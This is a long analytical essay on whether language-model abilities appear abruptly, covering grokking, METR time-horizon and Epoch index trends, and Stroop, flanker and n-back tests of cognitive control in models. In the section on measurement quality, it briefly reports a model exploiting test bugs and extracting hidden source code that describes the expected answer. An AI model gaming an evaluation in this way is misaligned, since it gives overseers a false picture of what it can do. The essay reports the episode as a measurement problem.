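Later studies covered in the survey by Berti and colleagues found mixed results. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 publicly available models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned the facts. They found sudden transitions, including in the loss, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies increased. The two results are compatible because Sun and Wang pooled thousands of models with different designs and training, which tends to blur any threshold whose position varies between models.

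### Gradual change behind a sudden score

In some networks, researchers have watched a new method form before it affects the score. The best-known case involves modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 makes 37. A small network trained on some of the possible sums first memorises them and does badly on the rest. After a long period with no visible progress, it suddenly gets the rest right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

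Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), worked out how the finished network did it. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

On a single circle, neighbouring answers would get almost the same score. The network therefore uses several circles, and the numbers move around each one at a different rate, or *frequency*. Only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

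Once they knew the frequencies, the researchers tested saved copies of the network from earlier in training. In one test, they kept only the part of the calculation that used those frequencies and measured how well the network did. In another, they removed that part and measured how much worse the network did on sums it had trained on. Removing it would make little difference if the network were answering purely from memory, so a larger effect in later copies meant that the network was coming to rely on the new method.

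These measures changed gradually. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a later study of similar networks, reports that the parts responsible for the new method appeared before the sharp change in test loss, but the memorised answers still interfered with it. Training also pushed the weights towards smaller values, which gradually removed the memorised answers and let the new method determine the output.

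The network had in effect replaced a table of answers with a method of calculation, as the makers of the multiplication program did in the earlier example. The new mechanism could solve problems that the table did not cover, and it formed gradually. All-or-nothing marking does not explain the jump in the scores, since the loss, a continuous measure, also changed sharply. The jump reflected a real change in the network, but it came after the mechanism had begun to form. The gradual measures would have been hard to use as a forecast, because the researchers could define them only after analysing the finished network.

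### Averages can hide jumps

A smooth curve can also hide jumps. Suppose there are 100 skills, and a model either has each one completely or lacks it. If every new generation gains ten more, the average score rises in a straight line, ten points at a time, even though each skill arrived in a single jump.

The loss of language models may fall smoothly for a similar reason. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and others that predicting text consists of many separate small skills, and that larger networks have room to learn more of them. A task that needs several of these skills would become possible only once the network had learned the last one, which would have little effect on the overall loss. Hong and Hong report a possible small-scale example in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). They trained a tiny model on Shakespeare,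 and its output changed abruptly from fragments to recognisable words while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one model and from measures they chose for the purpose.

Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Berti and colleagues describe cases in which performance falls and then rises on some questions while it rises and then falls on others, so the total barely moves. A general index of ability could therefore rise steadily while one part of cognitive control, such as inhibition or planning, improved suddenly. To detect such a jump, researchers would have to report each ability separately, and preferably each type of problem.

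### What a curve can establish

A curve of scores can show that performance jumped if the jump appears under several reasonable measures, the test is large enough to detect rare successes, and the models tested include intermediate sizes on either side of the jump. Repeated training runs would help rule out luck, but they cost too much for the largest models.

The shape of an accuracy curve cannot show whether there is a new mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks trained with different settings can solve even modular addition by qualitatively different mechanisms, though it argues that a more abstract description covers them all. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that accuracy curves, smooth or abrupt, cannot settle whether an ability is emergent. They would require researchers to identify a simpler process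 inside the model that explains the behaviour.

It is easier to test whether a model can handle new kinds of problems, as long as the performance curve comes from tasks unlike those in training. The 40-digit sums revealed a difference between networks that would not have shown up in their training loss.

A flat curve is also weak evidence of a limit. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even with 175 billion weights. Its developers suggested that it might have failed because it reads text only from left to right, or because of how they had trained it. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, a Google model that also reads only from left to right, later beat chance with 540 billion weights.

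## Does the record across model generations show a break?

Two records cover enough models to test for a break between generations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has estimated time horizons for models going back to 2019. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On both measures, progress sped up around 2024 and has stayed fast since, which looks more like a change of slope than a jump. But the measurements are less precise than they appear on a chart, and neither record measures cognitive control specifically.

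### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a skilled person. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two.

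A task has to be a single piece of work that nobody could easily split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In a typical long task, a programmer debugs a complicated system, and each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried.

Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

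p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person and p is the chance that the model succeeds. The fitted parameter h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The fitted parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated h for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. On this curve, success falls from 50% on 12-hour tasks to about 40% on 24-hour tasks, a smaller drop than the p^L formula would give.

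A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person needs to do it, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

### From minutes to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
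| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The first five values come from METR (2026), which re-estimated its series in January with a larger set of tasks. The last value comes from a November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It isn't strictly comparable with the others, because that update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives the last value second-hand, citing the news site The Information.

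In the January update, the growth rate also depends heavily on where the line starts. A line through the whole series since 2019 gives a doubling time of 196 days. Starting in 2023 gives 131 days, and starting in 2024 gives 89. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17, respectively.

Other estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days. A week before the January update, a main author of METR's original study, writing for METR (2026), said horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months. Faisal reports 3.6 months from the November update. A rise from 12 hours in February to a 40-hour week in September implies a doubling about every four months.

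### How good are the measurements?

METR's test suite has few very long tasks. In January, 31 of its 228 tasks would have taken a person eight hours or more, and none would have taken more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks, and the other times were estimates. When METR compared such estimates with measured times, it judged that about 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

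With so few long tasks, the estimates depend heavily on which tasks are included. When METR moved to the larger set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The change helped shorten the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve.

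METR also found that its fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting this in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less, so the measured growth became a little slower. The January values in the table predate the correction.

Even with the corrected method, a model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer.

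Cheating also complicates the measurements. In June, METR (2026) began to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and caught it exploiting bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

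Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues more broadly that the tasks are contrived and that the human testers are a small, biased sample. Both points undermine claims such as "agents can now do a week of work". They weaken the evidence for a trend less, because the same flaws affect old and new models alike, unless developers have become better at training for this kind of task in particular.

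### Jump, change of slope, or bend?

Suppose horizons have been doubling every six months. In a *jump*, a single model quadruples the horizon, and doublings then take six months again. After a *change of slope*, doublings take three months instead of six, with no sudden increase in the horizon itself. In a *bend*, each doubling takes a little less time than the one before.

A year after the change, the jump and the change of slope give the same horizon, sixteen times the starting value, so someone who tested only one model before the change and one a year after it could not tell which had happened.

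Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in *PlanBench-V*. They tested how well models interpret urban-planning maps, not how well they plan a sequence of actions. The best model in their first round, GPT-4o, scored 1.342 out of 2. The best in their second round, Qwen3.6-Plus, scored 1.701, and they call the difference a "clear step-change".

But two rounds of testing give only two points in time, too few to distinguish a break from a steady trend. The rounds also don't match the models' release dates. The "2026" round includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025 and which scored 1.472. In order of release, the three scores are 1.342, 1.472 and 1.701, which looks more like a gradual rise than a sudden jump.

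The size of the gain is also doubtful. A Qwen model drafted the reference answers, which professional planners then corrected, and this may have favored the newer Qwen model that scored highest. Without that newer model, the gain over GPT-4o would be 0.13, about the same as the 0.12 difference between the most lenient and the strictest of four language models that graded the same set of human answers.

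METR's series has many more points, and a change of slope fits them best. If there had been only a single jump in 2024, the doubling time would have returned to about six months, which hasn't happened. If the curve were bending steadily, the doubling time should now be well below the earlier estimate of 89 days, but the latest estimate is about 110. This is only mild evidence against a steady bend, because the tasks changed between the two estimates and the earlier one may have been too low.

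Claude Opus 4.6 is the best candidate for a jump. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast made when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the forecaster's median was 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. At 196 days per doubling, the gain over Opus 4.5 should have taken over seven months, but it took two and a half.

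Yet METR's March analysis found that most of this lead disappears when tasks with public descriptions and solutions are excluded. Excluding them reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by 5% to 10%. The gain over Opus 4.5 is then roughly what the 196-day trend would predict. Whether Opus 4.6 looks like a jump therefore depends on a few machine-learning tasks, which account for almost all of the difference. On one of them, the success rate went from 0% to 100%. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

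### A worked example on the Epoch index

The Epoch index is a cleaner test because it covers the release of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, and o1-preview scored 135.9 in September 2024.

The first step was 4.2 points in just over fifteen months, or about 3.3 points a year. The second was 5.9 points in under three months. At the earlier rate, the second step would have taken about 1.8 years, so o1-preview was about 1.6 years ahead of the earlier trend.

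This figure is sensitive to small errors in the score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that score were one point too high, the old slope would be shallower and the lead would be about 2.5 years, while if it were one point too low, the lead would be about one year. GPT-4 is also an awkward starting point because it was well ahead of its rivals when it came out. A line that starts there and runs through the period when others were catching up will be too shallow, so later models will look like a jump.

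Since o1-preview's release in September 2024, the index has risen by 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, o1-preview's gain of 5.9 points would take about five months, so the model was only about two months ahead of the new trend. Most of the apparent jump was the start of a faster rise.

AI Impacts, a research project, searched the history of technology for discontinuities, looking for jumps that would have taken ten years or more at the previous rate of progress. The first nuclear weapons are one of its examples. A jump of 1.6 years is far below that threshold.

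The ten-year standard is too strict for this question, however, because models could acquire a new mechanism of control without producing so large a jump. On the Epoch index, a ten-year jump would have meant a gain of 33 points at once, more than two years of progress even at the present pace. On METR's measure, ten years at 196 days per doubling would multiply the horizon by about 400,000. The comparison does rule out the most dramatic version of the claim, in which reasoning models far exceeded all earlier progress in one step.

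A similar question came up in 2026 about Anthropic's models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate, which is based on AECI, an index of benchmark scores, and adds that METR is uncertain about the cause. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the publicly released models alone could also have fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. In Zvi's view, Anthropic's unreleased models ruled that out because they continued the faster trend. A third round of testing could have helped rule out an explanation for the urban-planning maps in the same way.

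### Could horizons grow faster than exponentially?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks doublings of task length may get easier. Somebody who can do one-hour tasks may have to learn many new skills before attempting a full day's work, such as planning, taking notes and recovering from a dead end. But somebody who can run a one-month project already has most of the skills needed for a two-month one. If models learn these general skills, each doubling should require less new learning than the last. Ruthenis accepted this argument in principle but doubted that models were learning any such skills.

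Suppose that the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less. The times are 4, 3.6, 3.24 and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The horizon would therefore pass every finite length within 40 months. After t months, it would have grown by a factor of (1 − t/40)^−6.6.

| Months from the start | Growth with constant 4-month doublings | Growth with each doubling 10% shorter |
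|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 12 | 8 times | 10 times |
| 24 | 64 times | about 400 times |
| 36 | 512 times | about 4 million times |

The two curves are almost the same for the first year. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions, so its data could not distinguish eightfold from tenfold growth. By the third year, the curves are clearly different.

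The argument is plausible and explains how an improvement in cognitive control could matter more than its effect on any short test suggests, but there are several reasons to doubt it. METR compared curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity in finite time. However, most of those models came before the speed-up, so the comparison is weak evidence about recent years.

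Another objection came from a LessWrong thread, *tdko's Shortform*, in which tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter took this as strong evidence against the curve in *AI 2027*, which on the commenter's reading reached four hours by the end of 2025. METR later found a horizon of 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, still far below four hours. These results count against that steep curve but don't rule out a gentler bend.

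A horizon can also grow enormously without a sudden jump in ability. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a different definition of the horizon, the task length at which a model's success curve crosses that of METR's human testers. Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly caught up with the testers, so the two curves were close together and crossed only at 444 billion minutes. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same model's horizon would be 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date at which models match people would move only from early 2026 to late 2026.

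Finally, longer tasks may be harder to train for. A model can practise a one-hour task thousands of times, but the same computing power allows far fewer attempts at a month-long project, and the results may be hard to judge. This shortage of practice would then make each doubling of task length harder to achieve, even as general skills made it easier.

Results from real work are less impressive than those from tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that 80%-success time horizons on OpenAI's own research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

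These numbers put the 50% horizon in October at roughly two to three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. Naam is therefore right that the gap in the level of ability is very large. The growth rate is less clear. Fitting METR's sort of curve to OpenAI's four percentages gives roughly 1.5 to 2.25 doublings in seven months, or one every three to five months. The calculation is crude, and the mix of tasks may have changed, but it doesn't show slower growth than METR found.

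### What else raises the scores?

Neither record can show that cognitive control improved. The Epoch index combines many kinds of tests, and a model that simply knows more will do better on many of them. METR's tasks require more control because they are long and their parts depend on each other, but they also require a lot of programming knowledge.

The pattern of failures suggests that this knowledge matters. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 failed mainly because it lost track at random, most of these tasks should have had mixed results. It seems to have known how to do some of them and not others, although a task could also contain a trap that a model with weak control falls into every time.

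Practice raises scores as well. Developers have concentrated reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and METR's original tasks require similar skills. In terms of the street-crossing example, a model may finish a longer coding task because more of it has become habit. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on the judgement-heavy tasks in the November update. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. We would expect these results if practice explained much of the trend, though judgement also requires abilities other than control.

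The software around a model also affects its measured performance. When METR moved its tests from one system to another, the estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, though the tasks and the model's weights were the same. The intervals overlap, but a task-by-task comparison confirmed that the model did better on the old system.

Written reasoning may account for a larger share of the recent speed-up. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do when they must answer without a chain of thought. On 43 sets of test questions, GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of roughly three minutes, and this kind of horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But if the gap between them is even roughly right, much of the speed-up comes from what models do with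 written reasoning and tools. These could improve control, or they could just give the same habits more room to operate. Telling the two apart requires tests that hold knowledge and tools fixed and vary only the habit or distraction a model has to overcome.

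## What do psychologists' tests of control show?

Psychologists usually separate control from knowledge with pairs of short items that differ only in whether something misleading is present. In the Stroop task, for example, someone names the ink colour of the word RED printed in red (a *matching* item) and then in blue (a *conflicting* item). Anyone who can do the matching item knows enough to do the conflicting one, so if people are slower or less accurate on the conflicting item, the cause is *interference*. For models, interference means the loss of accuracy when irrelevant information suggests a wrong answer.

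In the *flanker task*, the distraction comes from neighbouring symbols. A person sees a row of arrows such as < < > < < and reports the direction of the middle one. The correct answer here is "right", but the other four arrows point left.

The *n-back task* tests how well people update their working memory. Letters appear one at a time, and the person says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. In a 2-back test, the third letter of G, V, G is a match. The third letter of G, V, V is a *lure*, because it matches the letter one place back instead of two.

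Researchers have to adapt these tasks for language models by either sending pictures or describing the items in text, and the choice affects the results a lot.

### Long lists of colour words

*Supplementary Materials – Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) compares models with people on the Stroop task. PNAS Nexus published the full paper in June 2026. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment, in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received images of one to forty words and either read the words or named the ink colour. In some lists every word matched its ink colour, in some every word conflicted with it, and some lists were mixed. Other lists contained office words or strings of the letter X, neither of which suggests a colour.

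PNAS Nexus' press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, gives the clearest figures. When every item conflicted, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stable through twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that GPT-4o scored 22% and Claude 76% with twenty words, and that people stay at around 95% in tests lasting up to an hour.

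On mixed lists, the models' accuracy on the conflicting items dropped to nearly zero. Some press accounts seem to confuse the two kinds of list. Dolan reports 1% accuracy for GPT-4o at both twenty and forty words, which contradicts the release and is probably a mixed-list figure.

The researchers counted correct items, not perfect lists, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the decline. A model with a fixed 91% chance on each item would still get about 91% of a forty-word list right. The models were almost perfect on the strings of Xs, so they had not simply lost their place or failed to see the colours. They also read the words almost perfectly, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. Length had a small effect of its own, as heise's *Stroop effect* reports that even matching lists produced more errors at forty words,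 but most of the decline came from the meaning of the words.

The near-zero scores on mixed lists support the same conclusion. A model that was guessing would sometimes name the right colour, so one that gets almost every conflicting item wrong must be consistently giving some other answer. Dolan reports that the models had gone back to reading the words.

In September 2025, the researchers ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar quotes them as finding only "slight" improvements, and PNAS Nexus calls the results similar. Neuroscience News goes further, saying these models also fell to nearly 0% on conflicting items in mixed lists, but the release gives no separate figures. The results are weak evidence against a large break between those two generations, at least on this task, because the sample was small. They don't cover models released since.

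### Do transformers lack a mechanism for control?

The researchers draw a much larger conclusion. TechRadar quotes their belief that the weakness is "inherent to the architectural constraints of transformer-based LLMs". A transformer's attention mechanism gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Patel told Dolan that this weighting can impose only a "soft constraint" on the habit of reading, whereas executive control would impose a hard one from the outset.

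Human control also looks soft, which is a problem for this argument. Most people who take the Stroop task are slower on conflicting items and make a few more mistakes. In the human data that *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used as a baseline, accuracy fell from 97.6% on matching items to 92.5% on conflicting ones. People answered with the word itself 4.2% of the time, and a hard constraint would have prevented those errors.

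The main theories of human control also treat it as a matter of degree. In Miller and Cohen's account, the goal strengthens the weaker pathway without switching the stronger one off. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland had built this idea into a simulation of the Stroop task in 1990. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* presents a more recent simulation, in which training pulls the system that follows the current goal towards a habitual default. When the goal and the default conflict, the system favours the right colour less strongly and takes longer to respond, as people do. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) derives the interference from efficient processing of language and perception, so some interference need not be a defect.

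A made-up example shows how much a soft constraint can do. Suppose that habit gives the word a strength of 4 and the colour a strength of 1, that the goal adds g to the colour, and that the chance of naming the colour is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − g)).

The mechanism is the same for every value of g. Without a goal, g is zero and the colour determines the response only 5% of the time. This rises to 95% when g is 6, and to more than 99% when g is 8. If g weakens from 6 to 1, accuracy falls to 12%.

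If we assume that every answer was either the word or the colour, we can use the same formula in reverse to estimate the colour's advantage over the word from GPT-4o's scores on all-conflict lists. The advantage is 2.3 with five words, 0.3 with ten, −1.3 with twenty and −1.7 with forty. It fell with every doubling of the list, and control did not disappear at any single length. A model that had no way to prioritise the goal would have read the words even in the short lists, so a mechanism that weakens as lists get longer fits the results better than a missing one. This is still a serious weakness, since people's control does not fade in the same way.

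GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can avoid the problem by writing and running code that does the task flawlessly, TechRadar reports. Patel told Dolan that using code or chain-of-thought reasoning gets around the test, much as a person could cheat by blurring their vision so they don't read the word.

That rule is reasonable for a test of inhibition but less convincing as an argument about cognitive control in general, because someone who blurs their vision to name the colour is still using a goal to direct their behaviour. People also prefer to avoid control. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* cites experiments in which people chose the version of the Stroop task with fewer conflicting items.

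Code and written reasoning should also be treated separately. A program that measures the colour of the pixels removes the conflict, whereas a chain of thought may leave the misleading word in view and restate the goal before each answer, much as the visitor to England reminds herself at the kerb where she is.

Patel also said that a few of the models were inconsistent about whether they used code. That inconsistency may be better evidence of poor control than the colour-naming errors. A model that uses a perfect method only some of the time resembles Claude 3.7, which produced the right algorithm for Sotala's sliding puzzle only after a question about it.

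The researchers claim less than the headlines suggest. "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," Patel told Dolan, adding that with more training they could probably manage longer lists. He expects such training to produce a skill specific to the task, while human control does not depend on heavy training. People do have an advantage, since they can follow the instruction to name the ink the first time they hear it. But the dispute is then about whether a model's trained skill would transfer to other tasks. Settling it would require training a model on long Stroop lists and then testing it on a different conflict, such as naming pictures with the wrong words printed across them. If the benefit carried over, Patel's prediction would be wrong.

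Extending the conclusion from a few models to all transformers also needs more evidence. The experiment tested only transformers, so it had no comparison with a similarly trained network of another design. Patel says his group has begun exploring ways to build executive control into the architecture. The architectural explanation would be much stronger if a model with such an addition maintained its performance at forty words while the performance of an otherwise identical model collapsed.

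Patel's team bases its argument partly on the assumption that models, like people, are much better practised at reading words than at naming colours, but this may not be true of every model. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) found interference in every model tested, but 37 of 43 did about equally well whether they reported the word or the colour. For those models, the Stroop task may test whether they can select one of two equally strong answers, which involves conflict resolution more than inhibition.

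### Control after a conflict

People usually do better on a conflicting item if the previous item also conflicted. Psychologists call this *conflict adaptation*, and many take it as a sign that the brain detects conflict and strengthens control in response. According to the abstract of the PNAS Nexus paper, transformers fail to strengthen control in this way as interference rises.

In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) found something that looks very much like this adaptation. Hu gave thirteen open-source models images of two coloured words and had them name both ink colours in order. In the key comparison, the second word always named a different colour from its ink, while the first either matched its ink or conflicted with it. Twelve of the models gave the correct second colour a higher probability after a conflicting first word than after a matching one. The exception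 was a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. It named every colour correctly in all conditions, as did a Qwen model less than half its size, so both had little room for improvement.

The effect can be large. The small model InternVL 3.5 4B got 17.5% of conflicting second words wrong after a matching first word, but only 2.5% after a conflicting one. When Hu disabled a group of internal features that were more active after a conflict, these error rates rose to 59.2% and 20.8%, with little effect on matching items. This selective damage suggests that the model has something that supports control.

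Hu points out a less interesting explanation, that a conflicting item may help the model identify the task. If the first word is RED in red ink, the answer "red" is correct whether the task is to read the word or name the ink. If the word is RED in blue ink, the answer "blue" is correct only if the task is to name the ink. The model's first answer is part of its input when it processes the second word, so it serves as an example of the task.

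This could also explain why mixed lists were so hard for GPT-4o and Claude, since every matching item makes the task ambiguous again. People show a milder version of the effect. *In Support of a Distinction between Voluntary and Stimulus-Driven Control* reviews experiments in which people had more interference when most of the list matched. In one, by Bugg and Chanani, the extra interference was 62 milliseconds for the items that made the list unbalanced and 39 milliseconds for the rest. These delays are very small compared with the models' drop to nearly zero accuracy.

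Once a model has read one word aloud by mistake, that answer stays in its context window as an example and may make it more likely to read the next word too. A few early mistakes could then lead to many more in a long list, even if every item conflicted. Researchers could check this by replacing the model's wrong answers with correct ones halfway through a list. If accuracy recovered, the main problem would be that errors cause more errors, and length would matter mostly because a longer list gives the model more chances to make one.

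### Fifty-four models on thirteen tests

Patel's team tested a handful of models on one task. Hou and colleagues gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download. These came from 23 families and ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. All but three answered without first writing a chain of thought, so Patel's complaint about written reasoning hardly applies.

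In the text Stroop task, models had to report the colour given by a label and ignore the word. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% when the word matched the label to 55.5% when the two conflicted, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models answered with the word on 37.6% of the conflicting items. In every model family, accuracy fell more than it did for people.

The nine models with at least 27 billion weights did much better. Their results on several tests, calculated from the differences that Hou and colleagues report, are shown beside those of people and of the whole panel.

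| Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors on conflicting items | 5.1 points | 37.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Flanker: extra errors on conflicting items | 5.9 points | 12.5 points | 15.9 points |
| Go/no-go: responses when the model should hold back | 21.4% | 25.4% | 0% |
| 2-back: false matches on ordinary letters | 7.1% | 32.8% | 42.2% |

In the *go/no-go task*, which also tests inhibition, participants respond to one colour but not to another. The task is hard for people because they must respond quickly. The text version has no time limit, so we can infer little from the models' perfect score about how they would compare with people under time pressure.

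On the Stroop task, the largest models showed an average of 4.3 points more interference than people (95% interval from 3.1 points less to 14.2 more), though only three of the nine models showed more than people did. A bigger model can therefore come close to human performance on this task without any special architecture for control, which counts against Patel's prediction about scale. However, the items were much less demanding than a picture of forty coloured words, and Hou and colleagues found no reliable relation between size and interference when they fitted a trend across models of all sizes.

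The n-back results are harder to dismiss. The earlier letters stayed in view, so a model only had to look two places back, yet the models often reported matches for letters that matched nothing nearby. They also had great difficulty telling true matches from lures. They accepted true matches at a rate only 4.8 points higher than lures, compared with 36.7 points in people. The largest models did no better on ordinary letters than the panel as a whole.

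On the 2-back task, written reasoning seems to matter more than size. Only three models reached 80% accuracy when matches and non-matches counted equally. They were the only three that wrote out a chain of thought, and they had between 4 and 14 billion weights. Three models are too few to prove much, but reasoning models may have gained a way of updating working memory that larger models answering directly still lack.

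Across the 13 tests, models did not become steadily more human-like as they got larger. On seven of the tests, more than 70% of the models scored over one standard deviation from the human average. In a bell-shaped distribution, only about a third of people score that far from the average. Sometimes the models were far from it because they did better. For instance, they recalled 13.5 words from a list of 16 on the first trial, while people recalled 7.2, but the list stayed in view for the models and people had to work from memory.

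The battery also included two tests of self-monitoring. In one, the models answered general-knowledge questions in French and rated their confidence. They were right 65.9% of the time and averaged 85.9% confidence, while people were right 72.2% of the time and averaged 79.3% confidence. To see whether confidence tracked accuracy, Hou and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ratings unrelated to accuracy would score 0.5, and ratings that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would score 1. People scored 0.714 and models 0.573.

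Yet the models had better information than they put into words. For 41 of them, the researchers could compare the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers. Those probabilities scored 0.763, slightly better than people's ratings on the same questions. Whether a model uses this information to correct its answers is a separate question, which requires tests that give it a chance to do so.

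In the other test, models judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden set of rules, then bet one or two sweets on each judgement. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always bet the same amount. Gemma3 27B, a Google model, was right 86.7% of the time and always bet one sweet.

This apparent failure of self-monitoring is mostly a fault of the test. When Hou and colleagues labelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models picked the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for. Only seven reliably chose according to the amount. The models tended to give a particular label, so their bets revealed little about their confidence.

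Hou and colleagues did not test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. They also did not give the text versions of the tests to human volunteers, so some of the differences may come from adapting the tests to text. Comparing small and large models can show the effect of scale, but it cannot reveal an abrupt change between model generations.

### How test format can hide ability

The wager is one of several cases in which a low score reflected the format. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording the prompt in a Stroop experiment with images raised one model's accuracy at naming the ink colour from 31.1% to 60.0%. A model could fairly answer the original prompt, "What color is the word in this image?", with either the ink colour or the colour the word names. It may score low on such a prompt because it misunderstood which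 colour the experimenter wanted.

The n-back task has the same problem. Hou and colleagues cite work by Hu and Lewis, who found that failures on it can come from misunderstanding the task rather than a shortage of memory. They also cite Hu and Frank on how a test's extra demands can hide what smaller models can do. Misunderstanding may explain some of the false matches in CogBattery, but it can't easily explain all of them, because a similar excess remained among the 32 models that accepted true matches more often than non-matches.

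Results on the Stroop test can depend almost entirely on its format. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) used a text version that stated the ink color of each word and told the model to report that color, not the word. Both models it tested, a Qwen and a Gemma, got every item right. A perfect score is as uninformative as a score on a misunderstood question, because it doesn't show how much distraction the models could have withstood.

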